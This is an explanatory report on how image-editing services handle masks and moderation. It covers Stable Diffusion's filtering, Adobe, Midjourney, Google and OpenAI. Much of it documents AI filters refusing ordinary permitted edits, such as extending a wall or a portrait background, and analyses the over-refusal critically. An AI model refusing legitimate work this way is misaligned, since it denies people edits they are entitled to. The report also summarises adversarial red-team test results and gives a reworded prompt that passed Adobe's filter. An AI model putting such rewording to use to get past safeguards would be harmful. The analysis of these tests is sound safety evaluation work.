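Kamachee and colleagues have a better comparison, because Stability AI seems to have changed its mind twice about including adult images in its training data. It filtered them out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, and users complained. For SDXL, released in July 2023, it published no details about sexual content in the data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer that it had gone back to including it. All three versions had open weights, so open weights can't explain the differences between them.

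The researchers counted modified versions of each model on a large model-sharing site. The last column below is their count of sexual models divided by their ratio.

| Version | Adult images in training data | Modified models tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other modified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | about 900 |
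| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Searches for sexual images showed the same pattern, with 128 results for version 2 and at least 179,345 for version 1.

The number of sexual models fell about 200-fold from Stable Diffusion version 1 to version 2, while the number of other models fell about 80-fold. People abandoned version 2 for nearly every use, and the drop in sexual models was only about two and a half times as large as the drop in others. Some users left because of the filtering itself, and others had different complaints. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit post that called the model poor for "celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", and they acknowledge that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed to the decline.

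Filtering probably made version 2 less useful for sexual images, but the counts exaggerate how much. The counts also show the limits of fixing an open model after its release, because people still had version 1 on their hard drives and those who disliked the new model kept using the old one.

### Counting video models

The same researchers looked for this pattern in ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in October 2025. They explored over 50 websites and online groups and chose the few where they could count search results: six Reddit forums, half of them sexual, a large model-sharing site, and an archive of that site's models. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the rest. A figure above 1 means the family appears disproportionately in sexual material.

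Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 16% of the results on the ordinary Reddit forums and 40% on the sexual ones, a ratio of 2.5. Its ratio was 1.5 for modified models on the sharing site and archive, but only 1.04 for finished videos, because Wan dominated both the ordinary and the sexual ones. Another family, LTX-Video, had a ratio of 0.04 on Reddit and 2.33 among modified models, so the ranking depends considerably on where one searches.

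Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for sexual content in general, because searching for intimate images of real people would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They assume that the models people use most for sexual content are also the ones they use most for images made without consent. That is plausible, since both need similar abilities. But the counts include invented characters and consenting adults, and a model that is good at cartoons could score highly without being much use for faking a real person. The researchers say they saw no sign that any of the ten models leaned towards cartoons. Search results are also a rough measure, since one of the terms for the model Wan was just "Wan", which could match posts about Obi-Wan Kenobi.

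Wan also complicates the argument for filtering. Alibaba reported that it had filtered inappropriate content from all of the training data, yet the model still ranked first. Alibaba gave the filtering one sentence in its technical report and did not answer the researchers' questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filtering was weak or later modification undid it. None of the ten developers reported testing what their model could do after users had retrained it for sexual content.

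### The US reports

Kamachee and colleagues also cite a rise in reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting line for child sexual exploitation. These reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, but remained a small percentage of all reports, according to Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety*.

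These figures cover several kinds of abuse, including the use of chatbots to get advice on grooming children. They are not a count of images, whether made with Stable Diffusion or another model. NCMEC began tracking AI in January 2023, five months after Stable Diffusion's release, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

The count also depends heavily on who reports what. NCMEC counts more than 400,000 reports for 2025, but an earlier version of its page gave 1.5 million. Of those, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing investigators could act on. Within the lower total, about 7,000 reports concerned users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material, and 30,000 concerned attempts to make it by uploading a file with a written prompt. More than 200,000 lacked the information to show how anyone had used AI.

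Companies filed 21.2 million of the 21.4 million reports NCMEC received in 2025 on every kind of exploitation, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A model on a home computer sends no reports, so its output enters the figures only if somebody shares it and a company or member of the public notices. The rise is good evidence that AI has become part of child exploitation, but it doesn't reliably show what share local models are responsible for.

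### Whether refusals only move people elsewhere

If people can use local models to make any image a hosted service refuses to make, the company's refusal may do little except push the customers most likely to cause harm toward tools with no oversight.

Some people move to local models because of the filters on hosted tools. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, three of whom disclosed making intimate images of real people without consent. Some of the 28 had started after a safety filter on a general-purpose tool made them curious. Many had a background in computing. But the researchers recruited from communities of people who make this material, so their sample could not include anyone who gave up after running into a filter.

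Kamachee and colleagues think many people who would make intimate fakes with an app would not set up a local model to do it. A substantial share of those who make such images are teenagers, often with little technical skill, who may not install software and learn to use it. The paper cites research on online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined users could still find the files. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute and might try harder or lose interest.

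Cui and colleagues provide more direct evidence that skill and equipment were still obstacles in 2026, three and a half years after Stable Diffusion's release. On the message board they studied, people who could not make such images themselves posted a photograph and asked someone else to do it. The researchers could match only 22.6% of 16,876 requests to a result, though they probably missed some because their software relied on recognising faces. The cost of hardware also mattered. SDXL needed a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, while the leading open video model needed 24 GB. Cui and colleagues think this helps to explain why images still outnumbered videos about two to one.

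People on the same board get round these obstacles by relying on skilled users, one of whom can serve hundreds of people with no skill. The 61 users who posted under a name produced about a fifth of all the fakes, and one of them posted 780. Seventeen of the 61 also gave others technical advice. Obstacles that stop most people therefore prevent less harm than the number stopped would suggest, and even less once someone packages a local model as a website where users only have to upload an image.

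A hosted company's refusal probably still stops some abuse, mostly by people acting on impulse, and it works best when the next tool is much harder to use. Unfortunately, that difficulty also affects people whose requests were harmless. If a hosted editor wrongly rejects the wedding photograph, the granddaughter needs a graphics card and a free evening to remove the stain herself, and she may well give up.

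## Exact masks behind a company filter in Photoshop and Midjourney

The granddaughter could also repair her wedding photograph in Photoshop, Adobe's image editor. Its Generative Fill tool lets her select the missing corner, describe what belongs there and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. She doesn't need a powerful graphics card, but she does need an account, an internet connection and credits, and Adobe may refuse the edit. The AI image generator Midjourney has offered something similar for uploaded photographs since October 2024, at first only to its most committed customers.

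### From selection to new layer

To fill the corner, she draws around it with any of Photoshop's selection tools, picks a model from a menu, types "stone church doorway" and clicks Generate. Photoshop sends the request to the server, where the model needs some of the surrounding photograph as well as the selection. She chooses one of the results, and Photoshop places it over the photograph in a new layer that is transparent everywhere except the filled corner.

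The original photograph stays in the layer underneath, so the bride looks exactly as she did in the scan. This has the same effect as pasting the original pixels back outside the mask, except that Photoshop keeps the two pictures separate until the granddaughter merges them. If she dislikes the doorway, she can delete the new layer and the gap comes back. If she sees a seam, she can soften the layer's edge or adjust its colour by hand, which would be harder with a tool that returns one flat image.

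Adobe's *Common generative AI issues in Photoshop* lists some less obvious conditions for using the generative features. The file must have 8 bits per colour, so a photographer who works in 16 bits for finer tones has to convert it first. The features are also unavailable in several countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, whatever the edit contains. Sanctions may explain part of that list. Someone in Tehran with Stable Diffusion on a hard drive can still use it.

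### Adobe's rules and what users report

In its current guidelines, dated 15 May 2026, Adobe forbids customers to use its generative tools for pornographic material, explicit nudity, glorifying graphic violence, violating other people's privacy, or spreading deceptive content that could cause real harm. Adobe may use software and human reviewers to check prompts, uploaded pictures and results. It may disable the accounts of people who break the rules, and report to NCMEC any material that exploits children. If a photographer uses Generative Fill on a picture stored only on their own computer, a reviewer may therefore see it.

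These rules don't forbid walls or stockings, but users have complained about refusals of both. *Generated images violate user guidelines* (2023), a thread on Adobe's forum that drew 1,087 replies, began in May 2023 with a picture of a woman in a bunny outfit. Generative Fill completed one of the ears, then refused to extend the picture downwards to show more of her legs.

That November, Adobe community manager Pete.Green (2023) announced in *Updates to issues encountered while generating images (User Guidelines Violations)* that the company had made its filters less sensitive and was "still working to find the right balance". Customers could request a review from the refusal message. Complaints continued in the replies. The filter blocked one user's attempt to extend a website portrait of two married financial advisers below the waist, with the husband's arm around his wife. A photographer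 of models in lingerie and swimwear could not extend the backgrounds. Another user reported that Generative Fill rejected even the prompt "wall" for a picture of a person in trousers and a tank top beside an open window.

Outsiders can't check these stories, and people whose edits went through had little reason to post, so the thread isn't evidence of how often the filter wrongly refuses edits. Measuring that would require submitting many harmless edits and counting the refusals.

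The complaints give some hints about what the filter examines. The user who asked for a wall said the same prompts worked on a blank canvas and failed only inside an existing photograph, which suggests the filter reacted to the person in the picture or to the result. In other cases the wording seems to have mattered. A user adding a mask to a cartoonish fox found that "ww2 gasmask cyberpunk" failed and "scifi gas mask" worked. The same user could not add a "railgun" to a drawing of a starship.

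Adobe's customers often have to guess why an image was refused. *Known Issues in Photoshop Elements 2026*, Adobe's help page for the simpler version of Photoshop, advises people who get an error message to reword the prompt. Rewording is little use if the photograph caused the refusal. In November 2025, markallender (2025) asked Adobe in *User Guidelines???* to tell users why it had rejected an image, and a forum volunteer replied that others had been requesting this for a long time. Adobe may have a reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would also help people with bad intentions. But the vagueness wasted the time of the portrait photographer, who eventually went back to building the picture by hand.

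The photographer of lingerie models argued that if Photoshop can already tell a subject from a background, it should ignore the subject when the user is only changing the background. The request is reasonable, and a mask makes it possible in principle, but it would not settle every case. In the bunny picture, the selection covered an empty strip below the photograph, but the model would have had to fill that strip with legs.

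### Other companies' models inside Photoshop

Until September 2025, Generative Fill used Adobe's own Firefly models. Then Adobe's *Photoshop Beta expands Generative Fill* (2025) announced two more for the beta: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nicknamed Nano Banana) and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext [pro]. Both edit images from written instructions and fit awkwardly in a tool built around selections. Capture's *Photoshop adds Nano Banana and Kontext Pro to Generative Fill* advised photographers to select the entire image before using either model, because they work best that way.

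If the granddaughter follows this advice, the new layer covers the whole photograph and contains a new likeness of the bride. The original scan is still underneath, so she can bring back the scanned bride by masking the new layer to show only its church doorway, then fixing any seam. Photoshop has good tools for this, but she has to do the pasting that Firefly's inpainting did for her. The tutorial site PhotoshopCAFE still recommended a Firefly model for filling a selection in 2026.

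Partner models also cost more. At the end of 2025, Adobe charged one credit for each generation with Firefly and ten with a partner model. According to Capture, Firefly returned three versions at a time and the new partner models returned one. At those rates, thirty versions of the doorway cost 10 credits with Firefly and 300 with Nano Banana. The interests of the person whose photograph it is don't depend on the price, so this limit is a business decision.

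Adobe calls only its own models "commercially safe", and that promise brings further restrictions. GlennWilliams (2025) complained that Firefly's video tool had rejected a card with a logo on it, although he had permission to use the logo and other models accepted it. A volunteer expert on the forum attributed the refusal to the trademark. If that is right, the filter was protecting Adobe's business customers from legal trouble rather than anyone shown in a picture. A customer who wants the logo can switch models within the same program, but gets a weaker assurance. Adobe's terms of May 2026 reduce this difference slightly by listing Google's image and video models among those eligible for Adobe's "supplemental coverage", for customers whose contracts include it.

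A request to a partner's model also passes through a second company. An Adobe security fact sheet shows the request going from the application to Adobe's Firefly service, then through a gateway to the outside company. Either company could inspect the picture and refuse it, so a request that meets one company's rules may still break the other's.

### Midjourney's first customers for uploaded photographs

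Midjourney already let people redraw parts of pictures that its own model had generated. In October 2024, it announced in *External Image Editor* that they could do the same with images from their own computers. They could expand or crop a photograph, or repaint a region and describe what should go there. A second tool, retexturing, kept the shapes in a scene and replaced its materials and lighting.

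A few days before launching the editor, Midjourney told its users, "we're not sure how to precisely restrict deployment of this feature", and surveyed them about who should get it first, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney tests new AI image editor for uploaded images* (2024). The company had reason to be careful, since it had stopped offering free access in March 2023 after fake images from its generator circulated on social media. It had restored the free tier only two months before the editor came out.

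Midjourney limited the editor to people who had generated at least 10,000 images, held a yearly membership, or had subscribed monthly for the past 12 months. It said this would give the community and the human moderators time to "ease into it gently". ETCentric's *Midjourney Makes Powerful AI Image Editor Available in Alpha* also reports that founder David Holz said he was adding human moderators as well as more advanced automated ones.

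These conditions select for committed users, but commitment is only loosely related to good intentions. Someone who has made 10,000 images may still want to humiliate a neighbour, but they would risk losing an account with a long history. Midjourney warned that it would ban abusers of the editor without a refund, so a yearly subscriber has more money at stake than someone who has just signed up for a month. The rule also limited the number of users while the moderators learnt what people would try. It didn't prevent contentious edits. Digital Trends reported that one early user had already changed the race of a model in a photograph.

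With the editor, Midjourney introduced a moderation system called the V2 AI moderator, which examines the prompt, images, painted mask and output together. Midjourney hoped to bring parts of it to its ordinary image generator later, to "reduce false positives and give people more freedom than ever". It makes sense that this stricter-sounding check could lead to fewer refusals, because a mask changes what a prompt means.

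### The same words in two places

The prompt "an open bottle of beer" produces a harmless edit when the mask covers a spot on a picnic table. If the mask covers the hand of a bus driver at the wheel, the same prompt produces false evidence that could get the driver fired. A filter that checks only the prompt has to allow both edits or block both.

Checking another part of the request by itself doesn't solve the problem. The photograph is an ordinary picture of a driver at work, and the mask is a white patch on a black background. A check on the finished image might well catch a driver holding a beer, but it can't show whether the edit added the bottle. If the photograph came from a road-safety poster that already showed the beer, and the user masked only the sky to make it bluer, the output would contain the same driver and bottle. To determine what the user did, the software has to compare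 the picture before and after the edit and look at where it changed.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for the bottle, 990 of them for picnic tables and ten for drivers. A text filter can either allow every request, including the ten harmful ones, or refuse them all, including the 990 harmless ones. A joint check that judges 95% of each group correctly would, on average, miss less than one harmful edit and wrongly refuse about 50 harmless ones. These invented numbers illustrate how much information the mask adds.

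A real word filter produces both misses and false refusals. It may accept "beer" for the bus driver and reject "knife" from a cook who wants one on a chopping board. A joint check can correct both decisions, while a stricter or looser word list can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

A joint check could help with the Photoshop complaints. For the person beside the window, it could confirm that the selection covered only the wall and that the model had added only more wall. For the bunny picture, it would have to examine the legs the model drew, which is a good reason for Midjourney to check the output as well as the mask.

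Checks that assess the picture and prompt together still make many mistakes when abuse is rare. In the invented example, about five in every six refusals would fall on harmless edits, because picnic tables far outnumber drivers. These joint checks also can't establish consent. Midjourney described its moderator as perhaps "the most intelligent AI moderator ever" but gave no error rates with that description, so its customers had to take the improvement on trust. OpenAI's GPT Image models also have a joint check.

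### Midjourney's editor in 2026

The restriction to loyal customers lasted about six months. In *Editor improvements and more*, Midjourney opened the editor for uploaded images to every membership tier. It said users should see fewer blocked prompts because its moderation had become smarter, though again it gave no figures. Fla's *Midjourney unveils updated image editor with layers and smart selection* dates the change to April 2025. It resembles OpenAI's change in 2022, when better filters also came with wider permission to edit photographs of people.

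To change part of a photograph, the user erases it with a brush or clicks on an object to select it, then describes what should replace it. According to the help page for Midjourney's editor, only the erased areas change. However, *Midjourney V7 Prompting Guide*, by clarinet, a member of Midjourney's support team, lists a fault from April 2025, since fixed, in which edits spread into unselected parts of the image.

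In August 2026, Midjourney invited everyone to test a new model that could follow written instructions as well as fill a marked region (*Edit Model for V8*). The same change of method had left OpenAI's customers complaining that their masks did nothing. On 24 September, four weeks after the release, Midjourney told users that targeted edits would now alter only the pixels they had selected, so that they could edit a picture repeatedly without degrading it (Releasebot, *Midjourney Release Notes*). The announcement suggests that the first version had been less exact. It also shows that a company can offer both instructions and an exact mask in the same product if it thinks its customers want them. Midjourney's help page, *Edit Model*, now recommends written instructions for general changes and the editor for a particular area.

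Midjourney has loosened its content rules much less than its access. Its *Community Guidelines* still ban nudity, sexualised imagery and gore, in definitions broad enough to include people in showers. They also forbid pictures for political campaigns and any use of a real person's image, famous or not, that could harass, defame or otherwise harm them. For the editor, they threaten "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of real people. The warning about bans without refund was still in place on 11 September 2026, when ConductAtlas, a site that keeps dated copies of company rules, saved the page.

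Some of these rules would block harmless work. A plumber can't advertise a new shower with a person in it, and a local candidate can't tidy the background of a campaign portrait. Midjourney admits to false refusals, and warns people who upload photographs that "seemingly innocent prompts may be blocked by our filters". That warning was still in its help article on turning pictures into video in the summer of 2026. A blocked request doesn't use up the customer's paid computing time. In October 2026, Midjourney added an appeal button for temporarily suspended users to the test version of its website.

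Uploaded photographs are harder for Midjourney to police than other pictures because they are private. The company calls itself "open-by-default", and members can report images they see on the site, but only the uploader can see an uploaded photograph or its edited version. This protects the privacy of personal pictures such as wedding photographs. It also means other members can't spot and report a cruel edit of a neighbour, so the automated moderator and staff have to find it.

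Midjourney also limits how people can access the editor. With rare exceptions, it offers no programming interface, allows one account per person and forbids automated use. Outside developers therefore can't easily build websites on top of it, as they did with Stable Diffusion. The ban on automated use also prevents a museum, for example, from using a script to repair a thousand damaged photographs.

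### Google's masks and settings for people

Google sold masked editing to developers through a model called Imagen 3. A developer sent the photograph and a black-and-white mask, and chose whether to remove something, insert something, replace the background or extend the picture. Google Cloud's *Edit images* explains that the software could also draw the mask itself for any of 194 listed kinds of object, such as lamps. For most edits, the guide recommended enlarging the mask by about 1% of the picture's width to make up for imprecise edges.

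The text prompt was optional. Without one, the model filled the gap to match its surroundings, which is often all that someone removing a lamp wants. A text filter can't screen a request that contains no text, so any moderation has to be based on the images.

Developers controlled images of people through a setting with three values: no people or faces, adults only (the default), and people of all ages. A furniture shop could choose the first, while a service that restored family albums would have needed the third, since repairing a torn photograph of a child may require the model to draw part of the child's face. The documentation does not explain whether the setting counted people already in the photograph or only those the model drew, so it is unclear whether the default allowed a user to replace a lamp beside a sleeping toddler. The developer made this choice for all of a product's users,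 and none of the values concerned consent.

Four further levels controlled how readily the filter blocked problematic prompts and results. Google set the second-strictest as the default and restricted access to the loosest, so here too a customer's standing affected what the tool would do. The default settings also added an invisible watermark that identified the picture as AI-generated. While it was on, developers could not fix the seed to make their edits repeatable.

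Google has since withdrawn this interface. Google Cloud's model page lists its discontinuation date as 30 June 2026, about a year and a half after its release. On 24 March, Google told customers in its *Vertex AI release notes* to move to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. In the forum thread *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30*, a developer whose app relied on users' masks wrote that the replacement did not appear to accept them. Another planned to switch to a different inpainting model and could not understand why every provider was moving to text-based editing with soft masks, which was less accurate.

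Google seems to have made the withdrawal to reduce the number of models it has to maintain, since the same notice retired its older image-generating models and recommended the same replacement for them. Fear of misuse is an unlikely reason. A wish to make editing simpler doesn't explain it well either, because the developers who lost the mask had written software to use it. The replacement is the Nano Banana model, which Adobe had put into Photoshop six months earlier. Photoshop customers can use it with layers and masks that keep the original pixels, but developers who buy it from Google have to build that part themselves.

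## OpenAI's GPT Image models and masks that only guide

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator built into GPT-4o, the model that already wrote ChatGPT's answers, and soon sold the generator to developers as gpt-image-1. Developers could send a mask with each photograph, as they had with DALL·E 2. The new model made better pictures, but it often changed parts of the photograph that the mask was meant to protect. Google's customers ran into the same problem a year later.

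OpenAI also screens these edits for misuse, so an edit can fail because a filter blocks it or because the model does not keep to the mask. Developers can usually tell which happened. A blocked request returns an error and no picture, while an edit that ignores the mask returns a picture with unrequested changes, such as a living room with the right lamp but a slightly different sofa.

### Drawing a picture piece by piece

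OpenAI (2025) described the new design in an addendum to GPT-4o's system card, which sets out the model's risks and safeguards. The new generator was "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", unlike DALL·E, which was a diffusion model.

An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time and bases each piece on all the pieces before it. Language models write this way, using pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a picture, a token might stand for one small patch. The model gives a picture of N tokens the probability

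p(x₁, …, x_N | photo, prompt) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, photo, prompt)

where xᵢ is the i-th token and the product runs over all N of them. To replace the lamp, the model takes in the photograph and the words "a brass reading lamp", then generates tokens for an entire room. It can refer to the photograph while it draws the sofa, as a painter copying a room can keep looking up at it. A good model copies well, but the sofa in the result is still a copy.

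The masking rule for diffusion models isn't easy to apply to autoregressive models. A diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, so software can overwrite the sofa with the original each time. An autoregressive model has no half-finished version of the whole picture to overwrite. Whenever the model reaches a patch outside the mask, software could instead replace the token it generates with the token for the original patch.

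That might work, but not perfectly. Image tokens are a compressed form of the picture, so the sofa would still change slightly when a decoder turned the tokens back into pixels, as happens with Stable Diffusion. And if the model draws from top to bottom, it would finish the lampshade before the fixed patches of the table were in place, so the lamp and the table might not meet. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its models for outsiders to know whether it has tried this.

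Most customers probably gain more than they lose from the new design. Because the generator is part of a model that understands language, a user can ask for a lamp that matches the door handles and expect to get one. A diffusion model given a short prompt and a mask would be more likely to produce a lamp that doesn't match.

### Blocks of 16 × 16 pixels

In the thread *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, support staff called this fault a known limitation and apologised for it, but could not commit to a date for precise inpainting. They noted that DALL·E 2 handled masks better but with "some compromise in image quality", so developers had to choose between an older model that followed masks more closely and a newer one that produced better images.

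In a related thread, *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, a developer asked whether the smaller gpt-image-1-mini made "a soft edit or a hard edit". Another post there, apparently from OpenAI, confirmed that masked edits with gpt-image-1 could affect nearby areas or "sometimes regenerate most of the image". It added that the model treated masks in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels.

A picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains 64 × 64 of these blocks, or 4,096. Suppose the mask for the lamp is a square of 100 × 100 pixels whose top left corner lines up with a block. It covers 36 blocks fully and 13 partly. If the model counts every block that the mask touches, it treats an area of 112 × 112 pixels as marked, about 25% more than the user drew. With the worst alignment, the square touches 64 blocks, and the marked area is 64% larger than the user drew.

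The extra strip on any side is at most 15 pixels wide, so the blocks can explain why adding a lamp damages the edge of a picture frame beside it, but not why a face across the room changes. The face changes because the model redraws the whole image and uses the mask only as guidance. Smaller blocks would make the mask's outline more precise, but the model could still change pixels outside it.

OpenAI has released several image models since then, but in early December 2026 its developer guide still described masking as "entirely prompt-based" and warned that the model might not follow a mask's exact shape. The company sends the model additional instructions along with the mask, so the mask works much like a written request to leave part of the image unchanged. The guide's example adds a flamingo to the pool in an indoor lounge. The prompt describes the entire lounge and not just the bird,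 which makes sense because the model has to draw all of it.

The guide also requires custom image sizes for the newest models to be multiples of 16 pixels. It gives no reason for the rule, but these models may still work in blocks of that size.

### Circles and comments

Images 2.5, released in September 2026, gave users other ways to show the model what they wanted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), users could place comments directly on a picture or draw a rough sketch for the model to follow. In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, a reporter tried the new tools on a design for a friend's tattoo. The friend circled the part she wanted to change, and ChatGPT returned revised designs.

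Developers have a similar option, called markup, for the 2.5 and 2.6 models. They send the photograph with a transparent layer of the same size that holds circles, arrows or sketches, and describe the change in words. The guide's example is a photograph of a kitchen with a red circle around a striped vase. The prompt is to make the vase cobalt blue, keep its shape and the rest of the kitchen the same, and remove the red circle from the finished picture.

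That last request is needed because the model interprets the circle and might otherwise draw it into the kitchen. A conventional mask never appears in the result, because software uses it to decide which pixels to replace. Markup can express more than a mask can, since an arrow can show where the vase should move and a sketch can show a new handle, but it doesn't protect the rest of the kitchen any better. Developers can't combine markup with a mask, and the guide recommends checking the result before using it.

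Two other settings affect how much of a photograph stays unchanged. One, called complexity, controls how much the model plans before it draws. High complexity, the default, helps with dense text and crowded layouts but can introduce unwanted changes, so a developer who wants to recolour a vase may do better with the lowest setting. The other is the model version. Flare is faster, while OpenAI recommends Sunburst where precise editing matters most.

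When developers use the image tool through one of OpenAI's language models, that model automatically rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. The developer can read the rewritten version afterwards. Someone who asks to keep a crack in the plaster therefore depends on the language model to include that request in the new prompt and on the image model to follow it.

OpenAI says that Images 2.5 is better at changing only what the user asked for, and that repeated edits no longer degrade the picture. Its announcement includes videos and praise from a customer, but no measurements. Axios found that the new model did a much better job of preserving the likeness of people and pets, though its reporter had early access and tried only a few pictures. The improvement is probably real, but a family looking at an edited picture of a grandmother will notice errors that a reporter testing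 a cat photo would not. Neither source measured how many pixels outside the edit stayed the same.

### Pasting the photograph back together

Developers who need an exact mask can paste the original pixels back themselves. For a small picture this takes a few lines of code.

A typical phone photograph measures 4,032 × 3,024 pixels, about 12.2 million, while the newest GPT Image models produce at most 8.3 million. If a developer sends the whole photograph, the result comes back smaller than the original, and enlarging it would blur the new lamp. The developer can get a better result by cutting out a square of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels around the lamp, sending only that square, and laying the result back over the photograph through the mask. The model never receives the other 91% or so of the photograph, so it can't change that part.

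The crop also helps with privacy, because OpenAI never receives the rest of the photograph. If the grandmother is sitting on the other side of the room, her face stays on the family's computer. However, the crop also leaves out the window that lights the lamp, so the model may put the highlight on the wrong side of the brass.

Seams are harder to avoid. When the model redraws the square, it may move the edge of the table by a few pixels, leaving a small step where the new part meets the old. A softer mask can hide a difference in colour but not a broken line. Jiang and colleagues also found seams in Qwen's edits. A developer may have to request several versions and keep the one that fits best, and OpenAI charges for each.

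OpenAI could paste the masked area of the edited image onto the original on its own servers and, like Midjourney, offer exact edits as an option. It hasn't explained why it doesn't. It may have decided that customers would dislike visible seams more than small changes outside the mask, or that too few of them want an exact mask to justify the work.

The loose masks seem to result from the model's design and a business decision not to work around it. Fear of misuse is a poor explanation, because the masks fail on pools and lamps as well as on people. OpenAI also apologised for them, promised to improve them and now advertises greater precision as a reason to buy the newer models. A loose mask would be an ineffective safeguard anyway, since it makes the rest of a photograph less faithful without stopping anyone from adding something false or humiliating.

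### How OpenAI screens an edit

OpenAI enforces its misuse policy separately, through checks before and after the model generates an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, explains that these checks matter more as the models improve, because more realistic pictures could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual or political images of real people. OpenAI advertises to families that the model can keep a person recognisable from one picture to the next, but the same ability can help someone fake pictures of a person they know.

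Suppose a make-up artist planning a film scene uploads a photograph of an actor and asks for a bruise under her left eye. Before the request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies and may refuse it. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and photograph together to look for malicious edits. After the image model draws the bruise, the safety model also checks the finished picture, and the make-up artist sees it only if it passes.

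Like Midjourney's moderator, the combined check can use details in the image that the written request doesn't mention. Lights and a camera in the background would support the make-up artist's explanation. But many actors send an ordinary portrait, and the same request with that kind of photo could come from someone fabricating evidence of an assault.

OpenAI seems to have given this kind of judgement more weight during 2026. In April, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described a safety model trained to reason about content policies. By September, the company described one trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well, and listed the combined analysis of images and prompts among its main safeguards. In both documents, it said it had moved away from matching pictures against a list of forbidden categories and towards judging how much real harm a picture could do. If this works,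 it should help the make-up artist, whose picture falls into a suspicious category but harms nobody.

Developers can relax the filters a little. The guide describes the standard level as limiting some kinds of "potentially age-inappropriate content", which suggests the setting is meant to suit an app's audience, like a film rating. The description doesn't address the consent of the person in the photograph. The developer chooses the level, so the make-up artist can't change it in somebody else's app.

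When a filter blocks an edit, OpenAI may tell the developer the stage and broad category, but it does not share its more detailed labels and scores. It advises most developers to show their users only a general message. The make-up artist may therefore learn as little about what went wrong as Adobe's customers did, even though the developer has the stage and category in a log file.

OpenAI also recommends, but doesn't require, that apps attach an identifier to each request, a scrambled version of the user's name or email address. This would let the company link repeated violations to one person without knowing who they are, so it wouldn't have to suspect everyone who uses the app. Its images carry an invisible watermark and a record of their origin, which can help others recognise a fake after it has spread but can't prevent anyone from making it.

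### What the tests measured

OpenAI tests these safeguards with prompts it writes to provoke forbidden pictures. In the April test of Images 2.0, the model made 3,112 pictures, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. OpenAI found that its image check would have caught 598 of these and its prompt check 529. Of the 87 pictures that the image check missed, the prompt check would have caught 60. That left 27 pictures that neither would have stopped, or 0.87% of all those made.

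Images 2.0 also has a slower "thinking" mode, which plans a picture before drawing it. Only 6.7% of the pictures made in this mode broke the rules, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. But the filters caught a smaller share of the pictures that did break the rules, 87.5% compared with 96.1%. As a result, 0.84% of the thinking mode's pictures were both forbidden and undetected, nearly the same share as in the ordinary mode.

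Softening a request affects the user's control. After a refusal, the make-up artist at least knows that something went wrong. If the model draws a faint shadow where the artist asked for a bruise, the artist can't easily tell whether the model toned the bruise down or drew it badly.

In September OpenAI compared both versions of Images 2.5 with the older model, and sorted the results of its hostile prompts into three groups.

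| Model | Safe picture made | Request or picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The new models look safer in the last column, but none of the differences there is statistically significant. For sexual content, the unsafe share was 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0. Those percentages would fit a set of 193 prompts. If so, the models let through only one, two and four unsafe pictures, and a few different prompts could have changed the order.

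The result for Images 2.0 also depended heavily on the test. Its unsafe share was 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September, a bigger gap than that between Images 2.0 and Sunburst. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed in between, so readers can't compare figures from different system cards to tell whether OpenAI's products are getting safer. The comparison within the September test is fairer because OpenAI gave all three models the same prompts.

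The filters block some subjects far more often than others. With Sunburst, OpenAI blocked 89.1% of the hostile sexual prompts but only 9.2% of the political ones, and 90.4% of the political prompts produced an image that the grader judged safe. This is consistent with a policy based on content, whereas the problem with masks occurs regardless of the subject being edited.

Neither test reveals much about photographs of real people. OpenAI doesn't report edits separately from pictures made from scratch. It also groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures, attempts to trick the model and requests based on images. For Sunburst, 1.64% of the prompts in this combined category produced an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The category also includes religious satire, so some of the successes OpenAI counts may be blocked cartoons that are legal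 in many countries and harm nobody shown in them.

The tests also don't measure false refusals. Every prompt was meant to produce unsafe images, so the results can't show whether the system blocks harmless edits, such as adding a lamp to a room or a bruise to an actor for a film. OpenAI treats a blocked prompt as a good result, so a system that refused every request would do well on these tests because it would produce no unsafe images.

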